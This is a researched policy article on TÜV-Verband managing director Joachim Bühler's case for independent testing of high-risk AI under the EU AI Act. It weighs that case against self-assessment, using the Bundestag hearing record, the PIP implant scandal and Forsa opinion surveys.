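# Joachim Bühler's public statements on AI regulation as managing director of the TÜV-Verband

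## Joachim Bühler, the TÜV-Verband and the AI Act's testing rules

Joachim Bühler is managing director of the TÜV-Verband, the Berlin association that represents Germany's TÜV inspection and certification companies in politics and the press. He previously worked for Bitkom, the association of the German digital industry. Bühler has publicly argued that independent bodies should test high-risk AI systems before companies may sell them. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires outside tests for some of these systems but lets the makers of many others check their own work. TÜV companies sell testing, so a stricter rule would bring them business. This is a reason to examine Bühler's arguments closely, but it doesn't make them wrong.

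### The companies and their association

TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein*, or technical inspection association. German drivers know the name from the roadworthiness test that every car must pass at regular intervals. *TÜV-Report 2026* (Bühler and Shahd, 2025) evaluated about 9.5 million of these tests from one year and found that more than a fifth of the cars failed and had to be retested.

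Cars are only part of the TÜV companies' business. Mobility brought in 27% of TÜV Rheinland's €2.98 billion revenue in 2025. The rest came from industrial services and cybersecurity, product testing, and people and business assurance. TÜV SÜD (2025) reports around 30,000 staff in about 50 countries and lists artificial intelligence among the technologies it helps to make safe. The TÜV companies are commercial businesses, not authorities, even when they carry out checks required by law.

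Their association is small by comparison. It had 14 members in June 2026, all organisations, and was funded mainly by their fees, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), its August 2026 entry in the lobby register of the Bundestag, the German parliament. For 2025, it reported lobbying costs of between €1.12 and €1.13 million and staff time equal to just over six full-time posts. The entry lists 64 legislative projects, including rules on medical devices, cybersecurity and the inspection of self-driving cars, so AI is one of many concerns. Members also lobby for themselves. TÜV Rheinland reported about €300,000 in further lobbying costs for 2025 in its own Lobbyregister entry.

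### The managing director and the president

The presidency of the TÜV-Verband rotates among the TÜV companies. The association announced that its members elected Dirk Stenkamp, chief executive of TÜV NORD, in June 2026 to succeed Michael Fübi, chief executive of TÜV Rheinland. Fübi stayed on as one of two deputies, alongside Patrick Vollmer, who heads TÜV SÜD. Bühler sits with them on the association's presidium as its managing member and is the only one of the four who does not run a TÜV company.

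The managing director runs the association's day-to-day business, which includes administration, contact with government and publicity. AWADO's *Jahresabschluss zum 31.12.2025* records that the managing member of the presidium commissioned the audit of the 2025 accounts. In *Lunch morgen und Antrag NRW*, an email to the federal labour ministry, Bühler (2026) passed on the association's opinion on a bill from North Rhine-Westphalia and asked for the ministry's view, the day before a lunch with the recipient. In a signed foreword to the TÜV-Verband's *Baurechtsreport 2026* (2026), on building safety, Bühler writes that operation, not paperwork, shows whether safety equipment works, and that someone independent should therefore test it. Bühler's case on AI starts from much the same idea.

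The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024) lists Bühler as managing member of the presidium in February 2024, three months before the member states gave the AI Act their final approval. The entry of 6 August 2026 still lists him, and there has been no sign of a successor since, so he appears to still be managing director in December 2026.

Not everything the association publishes is a statement by Bühler. When the TÜV-Verband (2026) called in September for compulsory tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, it quoted Stenkamp. Such a statement shows what the association wants while Bühler runs it, but it is weaker evidence of what he personally thinks or would stress.

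### The TÜV AI.Lab

Lift inspectors can draw on decades of records of how lifts fail. Few such records exist for AI, and the TÜV organisations set up a separate body, the TÜV AI.Lab, to work out how to test AI systems. Its staff also explain the law to companies. At an event for small and medium-sized firms in September 2024, Weindauer and von Janowski (2024) explained the AI Act's categories in *Prüfung und Zertifizierung von KI in der Praxis* and gave the audience an exercise in applying them.

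Weindauer and von Janowski told the firms that nobody can calculate failure probabilities for AI models, and that there are few statistics or lessons from experience to use instead. They also said that testers in many areas lack established methods, metrics and benchmarks, above all for general-purpose models. Developers change their systems often, they noted, and some systems keep learning after release, so a certificate can go out of date. The two concluded that testers would have to monitor systems continuously and in part certify them again.

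This matters for Bühler's case because a duty to have a system tested is only as useful as the test. But a company that checks its own system lacks the same benchmarks, and Weindauer and von Janowski presented the problems as common to companies and testers, so the difficulty does not obviously favour the other side. The TÜV organisations evidently think they have made some progress since 2024. They are trying out an AI certificate with pilot customers and plan to sell it from the end of 2026, according to the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen entwickeln Zertifizierung für vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026).

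### How a system becomes high-risk

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk systems. For limited-risk systems such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Something like a tool that polishes text carries no duties. General-purpose models, such as those underlying ChatGPT, have separate rules that mainly require documentation, with further duties for models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

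An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. Annex I, Section A of the Act lists twelve EU product laws, covering machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices among other things. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if that product's law requires an outside body to assess the product. Section B lists the laws on cars, aircraft, trains and ships. AI in these vehicles can also be high-risk, but the Act's requirements do not apply to it directly; the EU is to write them into the vehicle laws instead. The testing rules described here therefore do not cover vehicles, the field for which Germans know the TÜV best.

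The other way into the high-risk class is through use. Annex III lists eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- access to essential services such as credit and state benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- the courts and democratic processes

Systems that play only a minor role can be exempt, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for a human assessment or improve the result of work a person has already finished. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, first judges whether an exception applies. Systems that profile people never qualify.

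Broadly the same requirements apply to a high-risk system, whichever path led to that classification. The provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Digital Omnibus, an EU amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties.

### Who does the checking

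The Act uses the procedures of EU product safety law. Before sale, a product must go through a *conformity assessment*, which shows that it meets the legal requirements. In a *self-assessment*, also called internal control or Module A, the provider carries out this procedure itself. Otherwise it is carried out by a *notified body*, an independent testing organisation that a state has authorised to do so under EU law. Several TÜV companies are notified bodies. The legal requirements are general, and *harmonised standards*, which are European technical standards, fill in the detail. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers.

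Under Article 43 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, providers assess their own systems without a notified body in seven of the eight areas of Annex III. In the remaining area, biometrics, the provider may choose between self-assessment and a notified body, but only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the common specifications that the European Commission can issue in their place. If no such standards exist, or the provider has followed them only in part, a notified body must assess the system. A market surveillance authority acts as the notified body if police, migration or asylum authorities are to use the system. For products in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, which then also covers the AI requirements.

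The Act created few new occasions for outside testing. A product is classed as high-risk only if the law covering it already required an outside assessor, and the Act changes how much that assessor has to check. It newly requires a notified body only for biometrics, and a provider can avoid this by following the standards.

Software that ranks job applicants, for example, falls under Annex III, which expressly covers systems that filter applications and evaluate candidates. Because such software normally profiles applicants, its provider normally can't use the exceptions. The provider itself verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and enters the system in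 an EU database. Authorities can later demand the documents and act against a system that breaks the rules. But no outsider has to check the system before employers use it to reject applicants, so if the provider tested for bias on an unrepresentative set of applicants, nobody outside the company may notice beforehand.

Software that searches X-ray images for tumours and helps a doctor reach a diagnosis is a high-risk AI system because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment belongs to class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes must be assessed by an outside organisation called a notified body. The manufacturer writes much the same documentation as the maker of the ranking software, but the notified body examines it before sale and can refuse the certificate. Medical software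 in the lowest class, which manufacturers certify themselves, does not become high-risk by this route.

The legislators explained in the Act's recitals why they treated the two differently. Professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, and the risks of the other systems were of a different nature, so the legislators considered it right to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". Article 43 allows the Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to the remaining areas of Annex III by delegated act, without a new law, after it has considered how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

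### What the association asks for in the lobby register

The TÜV-Verband sets out its aims in the Lobbyregister's *Auslegung und Anpassung der Durchführungsbestimmungen zum EU AI Act* (2026). It wants the authorities to apply the Act in a workable way and with the highest possible level of protection, especially for high-risk systems in fields such as medicine and transport. It also wants to keep the risk-based approach, and it describes independent testing as an important contribution to a working single market. In 2024 it sent politicians three papers on the subject. A six-page paper went to members of the Bundestag and seven federal ministries in November, and a 15-page paper went to members of the Bundestag two days later.

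The most concrete request in the entry is "keine doppelte Notifizierung", no double notification. A body that a state has already authorised to assess medical devices, for example, should have AI added to that authorisation instead of having to apply for a second one. Article 43 partly meets this request, since it lets such bodies check the AI requirements once the authorities have examined their independence and competence for the task. The association has a stake in this because it also organises the interest group of Germany's notified bodies for medical devices, for whom a second procedure would mean cost and delay. Manufacturers would also benefit if more bodies were ready to assess their products in time.

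Another Lobbyregister entry, *Anpassung des KI-Marktüberwachungs- und Innovationsförderungsgesetz (KI-MIG)* (2026), concerns the German law that implements the AI Act and assigns its supervision to authorities. In it, the association asks for legal certainty for notified bodies, in particular on the criteria and procedures for their accreditation and authorisation. Both entries deal with how to carry out the Act as it stands, and the association does not use them to ask for outside tests of every high-risk system. That demand dates from the 2022 statement to the Bundestag, when the text of Article 43 was still open.

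## Should independent bodies test every high-risk AI system?

On 26 September 2022, Bühler was one of eight experts who advised the Bundestag's digital committee on the European Commission's draft of the AI Act. In its written answers to the committee's questions, *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog* (2022), the TÜV-Verband argued for testing every high-risk system. The document carries the association's name and lists two staff members, Patrick Gilroy and Johannes Kröhnert, as contacts, so its wording may not be Bühler's own. The Bundestag's verbatim record of the hearing, *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung* (2022), contains what Bühler said.

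### The written case

The association started from a principle that the draft already followed, that the rules should be stricter for systems that can do more harm. It applied this to checking as well as to requirements, arguing that if a system is dangerous enough to need special duties, a notified body should verify before sale that the provider has met them. The principle alone doesn't justify this, because legislators could also respond to higher risk with heavier fines or more inspections. The association therefore had to show that outside testers check compliance better than providers do.

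The TÜV-Verband argued that independent testers are neutral because they neither build nor use the system and so have no stake in the result. It also argued that they are competent because accreditation bodies regularly check their staff, equipment and methods. It said manufacturers often lack the skills or equipment for a full check, citing its members' long experience with other products but giving no figures.

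The association then argued that outside bodies should test high-risk AI, as EU law already requires for lifts and medical devices, because AI can also endanger people, property or privacy. The comparison works best for physical harm. An inspector can measure whether a lift's brake holds a given load. Recruitment software can pass one measure of fairness and fail another, so the result depends on which measure the inspector uses.

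Finally, the association argued that testing creates trust, which helps firms sell, and that "AI made in Europe" could become a mark of quality. It offered no evidence for this, and a voluntary certificate could give the same advantage to any firm that wanted one. At the hearing, Oliver Suchy of the DGB, the German trade union confederation, did report that many employers hesitate to adopt AI because they are unsure how it reaches decisions. But Jonas Andrulis, founder of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, told the committee that the draft would probably make his company less competitive, although it was one of the firms meant to benefit.

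### The demands and what became of them

In July 2023, when Parliament and the member states were negotiating the final text, the TÜV-Verband repeated some of its demands in *Empfehlungen zu den AI Act-Trilogverhandlungen*, a paper by Gilroy and Kröhnert.

| Demand in 2022 | July 2023 | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| End self-assessment for high-risk systems | Repeated | Keeps self-assessment in most areas of Annex III |
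| Reassess a system after a substantial change | Not repeated, but asks for a four-year limit on certificates | Requires reassessment; limits Annex III certificates to four years |
| Judge combined AI systems as a whole | Not repeated | Classifies a system by its product or intended purpose |
| Review product laws that leave AI toys outside the high-risk class | Repeated, now as a legal duty | Still ties the high-risk class to existing outside assessment |

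The association lost on the main point. The amendment it proposed in 2022 was also narrower than its argument, because it removed self-assessment only from Article 43(1)(a), which covered only biometric systems. The rule for the other seven areas was in Article 43(2).

The TÜV-Verband had more success on changes to systems. The Czech presidency of the Council had proposed deleting the duty to reassess a system after a substantial change, but the final Act kept it. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A provider that assessed its own system the first time may also do the reassessment itself.

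The TÜV-Verband demanded that combinations of components be judged as a whole because two harmless components can interact in harmful ways. It wanted authorities to be able to move such a combination into a higher risk class and have a notified body test it.

The toy example concerns a different gap, since most consumer products don't need an outside assessor and so fall outside the high-risk class. The association warned that an AI toy would escape the rules for this reason, however risky the AI made it. Bühler's example was Cayla, a talking doll with speech recognition that Germany's Federal Network Agency had banned in 2017 as a concealed listening device. The fault lay mainly in the doll's unsecured radio link, so Cayla is a better argument for testing the security of connected toys than for testing AI. The authorities also acted after the doll had been sold and children already had it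 at home. Bühler's general point still holds, because a toy that can hold a conversation poses new risks, and a rule based on the old ones can miss them.

Bitkom, Bühler's former employer, objected to the same criterion for other reasons. Its paper *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) notes that manufacturers of many products can avoid an outside assessor by following harmonised standards, so the need for one is a poor guide to risk. It adds that three of the four classes of medical device require outside assessment, although only the top class poses the highest risk. Both associations wanted legislators to consider the actual risk, but Bitkom wanted fewer harmless products in the high-risk class, while the TÜV-Verband wanted to include more of the dangerous ones.

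In its 2023 paper, the TÜV-Verband also asked for notified bodies to have access to source code and training data, and for small companies to get financial help with the costs. It opposed letting providers opt out of the high-risk class by notifying an authority, because it feared they would use this as a loophole. Bitkom objected to the same procedure because companies would have to wait three months for an answer. The exceptions in the final Act involve no such wait, which is closer to what Bitkom wanted.

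### What Bühler told the committee

Bühler, citing unnamed estimates, said that 5 to 15% of AI would count as high-risk and that the rest would face no significant restrictions. Patrick Glauner, a professor of AI in Deggendorf who stood in for the head of the KI Bundesverband, the German AI association, expected a share close to 100%, because he considered the draft so vague that even a Google search might qualify. Neither showed how his figure was derived. Glauner's seems inconsistent with the adopted Act, which lists particular uses as high-risk and exempts minor ones.

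Bühler argued that legislators who classed a system as high-risk should be consistent and require independent testing. He complained that, among stand-alone systems, the draft required this only for facial recognition and left the others "unregulated". That was an overstatement, because providers of the other systems would have had to meet the same requirements, although no outside body would have checked that they did.

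Most of Bühler's examples did not illustrate this gap. Bühler told the committee that nobody wants to be overlooked by cancer-detection software, but such software is a medical device, which a notified body normally has to assess anyway. Self-driving cars come under vehicle law. Bühler also said that the software of an Uber test car in Arizona had taken a cyclist for a flying bag before killing her. US crash investigators had instead found that the software switched between classes such as vehicle and bicycle, and never recognised her as a pedestrian. Apart from the doll, the only example in the opening statement that concerned a system its provider could assess alone was discrimination against job applicants.

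Bühler's best argument for independent testing is that testing a product is a different skill from developing it, so even an honest developer can miss a fault. He made it when Parsa Marvi, a Social Democrat, asked whether self-assessment was good enough and compared it to inspecting one's own car at the TÜV. Bühler likened it to schoolchildren marking their own dictations, but added that companies need not be acting in bad faith.

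Michael Backes, who heads the CISPA research centre for information security, described a driving system that developers had trained on virtual backgrounds. It learned to brake whenever the sun stood at the upper right, because of a pattern in the training data that none of the developers knew about. A second team using the same data might have missed it too, but a tester with separate data would have had a chance of finding it.

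Marvi also asked about changes after sale. Bühler said that Tesla could alter a car's ground clearance by five centimetres through a software update without a new inspection, even though a modification can make a moped fail a TÜV check. He conceded that nobody could repeat a full test every month and wanted new checks only for changes that affect safety. His proposal leaves open who would decide which changes affect safety.

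The demand for independent testing can't be dismissed as a sales pitch, because several people and organisations that don't sell testing services also distrusted self-assessment. Suchy asked the committee why the EU would create a high-risk class and then leave the checking to providers. The DGB later called it completely unacceptable that the Council planned to keep self-assessment. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* recommends mandatory independent audits, though it acknowledges that self-assessment reduces administrative burdens.

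Not all of these allies wanted a test for every system. Angela Müller wrote for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of algorithms, that providers have a strong interest in getting their systems to market (*Sachverständigenstellungnahme*, 2022). Müller proposed either compulsory external audits or a requirement that companies and authorities disclose their assessments for public scrutiny. At the hearing, Müller accepted self-assessment in some areas if researchers and journalists could see where a system was in use.

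### The case for self-assessment and later enforcement

A provider that assesses its own system must still meet the Act's requirements. If it doesn't, authorities can order the system off the market and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A careful provider therefore does much the same work with or without a notified body. An outside test adds a fee and delays a useful system's release. Glauner gave the example of software that relieves overworked doctors, who would still make the final decision.

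EU law also lets manufacturers assess many ordinary products themselves. ZVEI, the electrical industry's association, supported self-assessment for most stand-alone high-risk software in its *Stellungnahme zum Vorschlag der EU-Kommission für eine Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften* (2021). It argued that existing product laws had proved effective and that manufacturers' duty to analyse risks had been enough to keep products safe. Its members make those products and would pay for the extra tests, so it also has an interest, opposite to the TÜV-Verband's.

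Later enforcement has another advantage particular to AI, because a test before sale examines a system before anyone knows exactly how customers will use it. Jürgen Geuter, a technologist at the design studio ART+COM, told the committee that a face-recognition component built to check whether people are in focus could end up being used for something quite different, and that the risk can be judged only from the whole system in its setting. Müller made a similar point about discrimination, which can arise from how an employer or authority uses a system even if its data are sound. A later inspection can examine the version in use and the harm it has done. Andrulis wanted legislators to ban a few uses, allow the rest and adjust the rules as problems appeared, since companies already answer for the damage they cause.

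All this depends on someone noticing the damage. Unlike a driver whose brakes fail, a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether software treated her unfairly. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, reminded the committee of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a system wrongly marked tens of thousands of people as possible fraudsters. By the time anyone discovers such an error, it may have affected far more people than one biased official could.

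Enforcement also needs staff. Glauner, who opposed the draft, predicted that some countries would be unable to enforce it and claimed that Luxembourg's data protection authority had only five employees. Glauner meant this as an objection to the AI Act, but it is a stronger objection to relying on authorities after sale. The TÜV-Verband asked for well-funded authorities and a fixed number of spot checks, in addition to testing before sale. Testing before sale and checks afterwards can work together, and the dispute is over whether the later checks are enough by themselves. For software whose victims can't easily recognise the harm, they probably aren't unless authorities inspect without waiting for complaints.

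### Costs and a shortage of testers

The cost would burden small companies most. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, a written statement for the hearing, Abbou (2022) argued on behalf of the KI Bundesverband that only large companies could afford outside assessors. Andrulis said that documentation and certification already took great effort for a company of Aleph Alpha's size, whereas a giant such as Amazon Web Services could hire whole teams to do them. Strict testing could therefore protect the largest providers from competition.

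Glauner said that a law like this would always be a source of income for some, adding that this did not refer to the TÜV.

The association's answer was public money for small companies. The final Act instead requires notified bodies to reduce their fees according to a provider's size, so testers bear part of the cost or pass it on to larger clients. None of the experts at the hearing said what a test would cost, so the size of the problem remained unclear. Abbou also doubted that small firms could afford self-assessment, because they would have to build a quality management system from scratch. Part of the burden therefore comes from the requirements themselves and would remain without outside testing. The objection to outside testing is strongest for a small provider that changes its product often and would have to pay for each new assessment.

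There may also be too few testers. Bitkom (2025) warned that notified bodies in fields such as medical devices were already under strain and were neither clearly authorised nor equipped for the AI Act's new duties. If legislators required the same bodies to test recruitment, credit and education software, the queues would grow, and makers of medical devices could wait longer even though the Act's self-assessment rules never applied to them.

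Extending existing authorisations instead of starting new procedures, as the TÜV-Verband requests, would ease the shortage of testers somewhat, but it would not create inspectors who understand AI. The shortage doesn't rule out compulsory testing for good, because legislators could phase it in slowly, beginning with the uses where errors do the most damage. Until there are enough testers, though, a compulsory test would keep safe systems off the market along with unsafe ones and let the available testers charge more.

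### Can anyone test AI reliably?

Bühler told the committee that the question of whether AI can be tested had long been answered with "yes", and pointed to work on medical products and self-driving cars. Later in the same statement, Bühler said that test methods and tools that might not yet exist could be developed. Both remarks can be true because some kinds of AI are easier to test than others, but the second shows that the first was too sweeping. Two years later, TÜV AI.Lab staff told companies that testers in many areas still lacked established methods.

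Backes said part of the difficulty is that large AI systems have billions of parameters, and researchers often can't trace why a system reached a decision. Backes added that rules only work if someone can at least establish that a provider has broken them. Geuter wrote that it was becoming harder to make reliable statements about how software components behave together, and that only extensive tests could ensure that a system does no harm.

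In 2023, the TÜV-Verband responded to the objection that notified bodies lacked the expertise to assess foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other applications run. Parliament wanted providers to assess their own models for this reason. The association conceded that comprehensive test tools for these models did not exist, but replied that any assessor, including the provider, would face the same problem. It asked for transition periods in which standards bodies and testers could develop the methods.

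This reply is only partly right. The provider has an advantage over an outside assessor because it built the model and has its data and development history. A certificate from a known testing company can also do harm if the test was poor, since customers may check less carefully themselves. But testers can be useful without understanding every internal step. For instance, they can run recruitment software on applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the results. A duty to test makes most sense where such a method exists.

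### Testers whose clients pay them

The association argues that testers have no conflict of interest because they neither build nor use the product, but this leaves out how they are paid. The manufacturer normally chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so a body with a reputation for strictness may lose clients to a more lenient one. Accreditation and state supervision are meant to prevent this, but a scandal involving one of the TÜV companies shows that they can fall short.

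TÜV Rheinland was the notified body that approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never examined its business records or had the implants inspected. By the time French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

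Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), the EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty under the law at the time to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But a notified body with evidence that a device might not meet the requirements had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that the role of notified bodies was to protect patients, but that national law determined when patients could claim damages from them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2021, in a case brought by other women, the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it.

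PIP hid the fraud and the law required little of the inspectors, so the case doesn't prove that fees made them lenient. But a tester that depends on its client for business has little reason to do more than the law requires, so the exact requirements matter a great deal. The EU has since tightened them, and notified bodies for medical devices must now test samples and make unannounced visits at least once every five years. The case also gives little support to advocates of self-assessment, because a company willing to deceive its inspector would hardly have reported itself. However, a public authority found the fraud, which supports their argument for public oversight.

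Car inspections show that testers often fail the people who pay them. More than a fifth of the cars in the latest *TÜV-Report* failed, although their owners had chosen and paid the inspection company. The inspector also earns a fee for the retest, so leniency isn't always more profitable. But these figures concern wear in used cars and don't show how many faults inspectors overlook. They also come from a test in which the inspector checks the car itself against fixed limits.

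Under the AI Act, a notified body mainly examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, though it must run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests unsatisfactory. This is closer to TÜV Rheinland's work at PIP than to a car inspection. The association's request for source code and training data therefore deserves more attention than it got. The final Act gives notified bodies access to the data sets, but to the trained model only after they have exhausted other reasonable means of checking. The association did not propose in either paper that anyone other than the provider choose or pay the tester.

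## ChatGPT, opinion surveys and press coverage

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months after Bühler had asked the Bundestag committee for outside tests of high-risk AI. Within a year, more than a third of Germans had tried it. The TÜV-Verband had the polling institute Forsa ask people what they thought of such tools, and the press printed short quotations from Bühler alongside the results. He did not have to answer follow-up questions in these, as he had at the hearing.

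### Bühler on ChatGPT and work

*One year of ChatGPT*, a November 2023 report by the German news agency dpa, quoted Bühler as saying that AI was "here to stay" and not a passing hype. He also pointed to public mistrust and called for consistent regulation. At the time, Robert Habeck, the federal economics minister, wanted the AI Act to regulate particular applications and leave the underlying models largely alone. Bühler wanted at least basic transparency obligations for the models too. This was a modest demand, since a provider can disclose information without any outside test. The adopted Act is closer to Bühler's position because it contains such obligations.

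In March 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute had gone further, calling on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Italy's data protection authority then blocked ChatGPT, and Germany's data protection commissioner started a debate about a German ban. Achim Berg, then president of Bitkom, said in its *ChatGPT & Co* (2023) that this debate was going in "completely the wrong direction". He wanted Germany to develop AI faster and Europe to write workable rules for its use.

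In the dpa report, which does not mention the letter, Bühler asked for neither a ban nor a pause. Both associations therefore wanted AI to be developed and regulated. Berg spoke of rules for the use of AI, while Bühler also wanted rules for the models.

Berg and Bühler said similar things about AI at work. Berg expected AI to become as normal in offices as the PC. Bühler, quoted in heise online's *AI in the workplace*, also compared AI to the PC and said it would change work "from plant engineering to dental technology". Employees who did not learn to use it would "be left behind". In the trade fair website Valve World Expo's report on the same survey, he added that AI could make Germany more productive if companies had standards, safe systems and trained staff. Several TÜV companies sell training courses, so this advice could bring them business. It had some basis, though, because only 19%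 of employees in the survey said their employer had issued rules on using AI.

By November 2026, Bühler was calling the spread of AI among all age groups a great opportunity (Neiss, 2026, *TÜV-KI-Studie 2026*). He said that what would matter was how much people gained from AI and how far they stayed in control of their use of it.

### What the surveys found

Forsa questioned 1,001 to 1,009 people aged 16 or over in each of the 2023, 2024 and 2026 surveys. With samples of this size, chance alone can shift a result by up to about three percentage points, and by more for subgroups such as employees.

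| Survey | Had used AI | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 (1,008 people) | 37% (ChatGPT only) | 83% want legal requirements for safe AI; 56% have no confidence in the results of generative AI |
| October 2024 (1,001 people) | 53% | 72% of employees think AI cannot replace their job |
| 2025 | 65% | 79% see incalculable risks; 53% of users trust the answers |
| November 2026 (1,009 people) | 81% | 90% see incalculable risks; 94% want compulsory independent tests of risky systems; 73% find voluntary certification important |

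Use has grown quickly, but the first two figures in the second column are not directly comparable because the 2023 figure covers only ChatGPT, which 23% had used that April, while the later ones cover generative AI in general. The growth since 2024 is too large to be due to chance. In the latest year it was strongest among people aged 65 and over, where the share of users rose from 35% to 61%. ChatGPT's lead also narrowed. The share of AI users who had used it fell from 85% in 2025 to 76% in 2026, while the share who had used Google's Gemini rose from 33% to 60%.

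The October 2024 survey included 668 employees according to heise online, or 663 according to Valve World Expo. About 31% used generative AI for work. Half expected very many people to lose their jobs because of AI, but only 7% feared for their own. heise online compared this with another survey, the D21 Digital Index, in which 15% feared that AI would make them superfluous. Such results depend on how the question is worded. In the association's surveys, 63% of employees considered AI training useful in 2023 and 60% in 2024, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

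Two other findings reached the trade press. BigData-Insider's *TÜV-Verband e.V*, the outlet's page on the association, lists a December 2024 article about consumers' low trust in AI policy, and articles from March and April 2025 headlined that almost one in three AI users finds errors in ChatGPT and similar tools. The one-in-three figure depends on whether users check the answers, so it doesn't measure how often the tools are wrong. heise online reports that 78% of Germans said in the October 2024 survey that they checked, but only 53% had used such tools, so the 78% presumably refers to users.

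### Do Germans want compulsory outside tests?

The association has used the 83% from 2023 as evidence of public support. The TÜV-Verband press release *Große Mehrheit fordert gesetzliche Vorgaben für sichere KI* ("Large majority demands legal requirements for safe AI") calls for the AI Act to be passed quickly. The figure supports having a law, but it doesn't help decide who should do the checking. Self-assessment under the AI Act is also a legal requirement, so someone among the 83% could be content with it.

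The finding that 56% had no confidence in the results of generative AI is even weaker evidence for Bühler's main demand. Even if legislators had accepted that demand in full, most of the answers people distrust would still have come from ordinary chatbots, which would not have required independent testing.

The 2026 survey addresses the question much more directly. According to Neiss, 94% favoured compulsory independent tests before risky systems go into use, and 91% wanted new tests after substantial changes or updates. Bühler had argued for both in 2022. Taken at face value, the answers mean hardly anyone in Germany agrees with how the AI Act treats recruitment or credit software.

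These survey results probably shouldn't be taken quite at face value. Neiss does not give the wording of the question, so it's unclear whether respondents had to weigh the fees and delays that tests bring, or what they understood by a risky system. Bitkom, by contrast, printed its questions below the results of its 2023 survey of 603 companies. Respondents to the 2026 survey also gave much the same answer about every safety measure, with 95% considering a duty to report serious incidents important, so their answers don't show what they would give up to get these measures.

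Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026) similarly reports that 92% of respondents want an emergency off switch for all AI systems. Bitkom represents companies that build and sell AI, so the TÜV-Verband's interest in testing can't be the only reason for its own high figures. But taken literally, "all AI systems" includes spelling checkers, and near-unanimous support for such a sweeping measure suggests that many people will agree to almost anything that sounds safe. Most respondents still saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk.

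The question of whom people would most trust to check the safety of AI systems reliably is a better guide, because respondents had to choose. Independent testing organisations got 55%, manufacturers 6% and all other answers together 39%. This is good evidence that the public would trust an outside test more than a self-assessment. It does not show whether the test would deserve that trust or whether the law should require it.

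The 73% support for voluntary certification is not evidence of support for compulsory testing. Companies can already buy voluntary certificates under present law, and people who value them may think them sufficient. The lower figure does suggest that respondents distinguished between the proposals, and that compulsory tests of risky systems appealed to more of them than a voluntary seal.

The share of people who fear incalculable risks rose from 79% to 90% in a year, probably not just by chance. However, people who share this fear may want different responses, such as bans, more research, stricter liability or outside tests. Testers will also struggle to assess a risk if it really is incalculable.

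The same surveys also cast doubt on the association's 2022 argument that testing would create trust and so help companies sell. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people who had used AI rose by 16 percentage points even as their worries grew, so the lack of independent certificates has evidently not been much of an obstacle for consumers. Mistrust still limits what people use, since 61% of AI users had avoided certain services or functions because of data protection concerns. Employers and hospitals may also be more cautious buyers than people trying a free chatbot.

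### The certificate

The TÜV organisations sell AI certification to people and companies who want more assurance. On 7 September 2026, the TÜV-Verband announced a joint certification programme for AI and cited the 79% who feared incalculable risks, a figure from the previous year. On 26 November, two days after the press reported the new survey, the TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb* announced the programme's launch and cited the 73% who considered voluntary certification important. It is not improper for a seller to ask whether people want its product, but the exact wording of the questions matters more because the surveys serve as both political argument and marketing.

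The TÜV AI.Lab developed the programme. Hesse (2026), in *TÜV startet 2027 gemeinsames KI-Zertifizierungsprogramm*, describes three certifications that companies can choose separately:

- **AI Core Check** covers basic quality and safety requirements for systems outside the high-risk class.
- **AI Risk Coverage** looks at the risks of a particular use. Assessors study documents and visit the site to see how the provider limits these risks.
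- **AI Assurance** adds tests of selected properties of the system, such as how well it copes with unexpected inputs.

A buyer would need to know which of the three a company holds. Hesse mentions tests of how the system itself behaves only for AI Assurance, and even there the assessors test only selected properties. A certificate for AI Risk Coverage could show that a provider has sensible procedures without showing that its software makes few mistakes. Hesse says that a certificate must make clear what the testers examined and that it cannot guarantee error-free AI.

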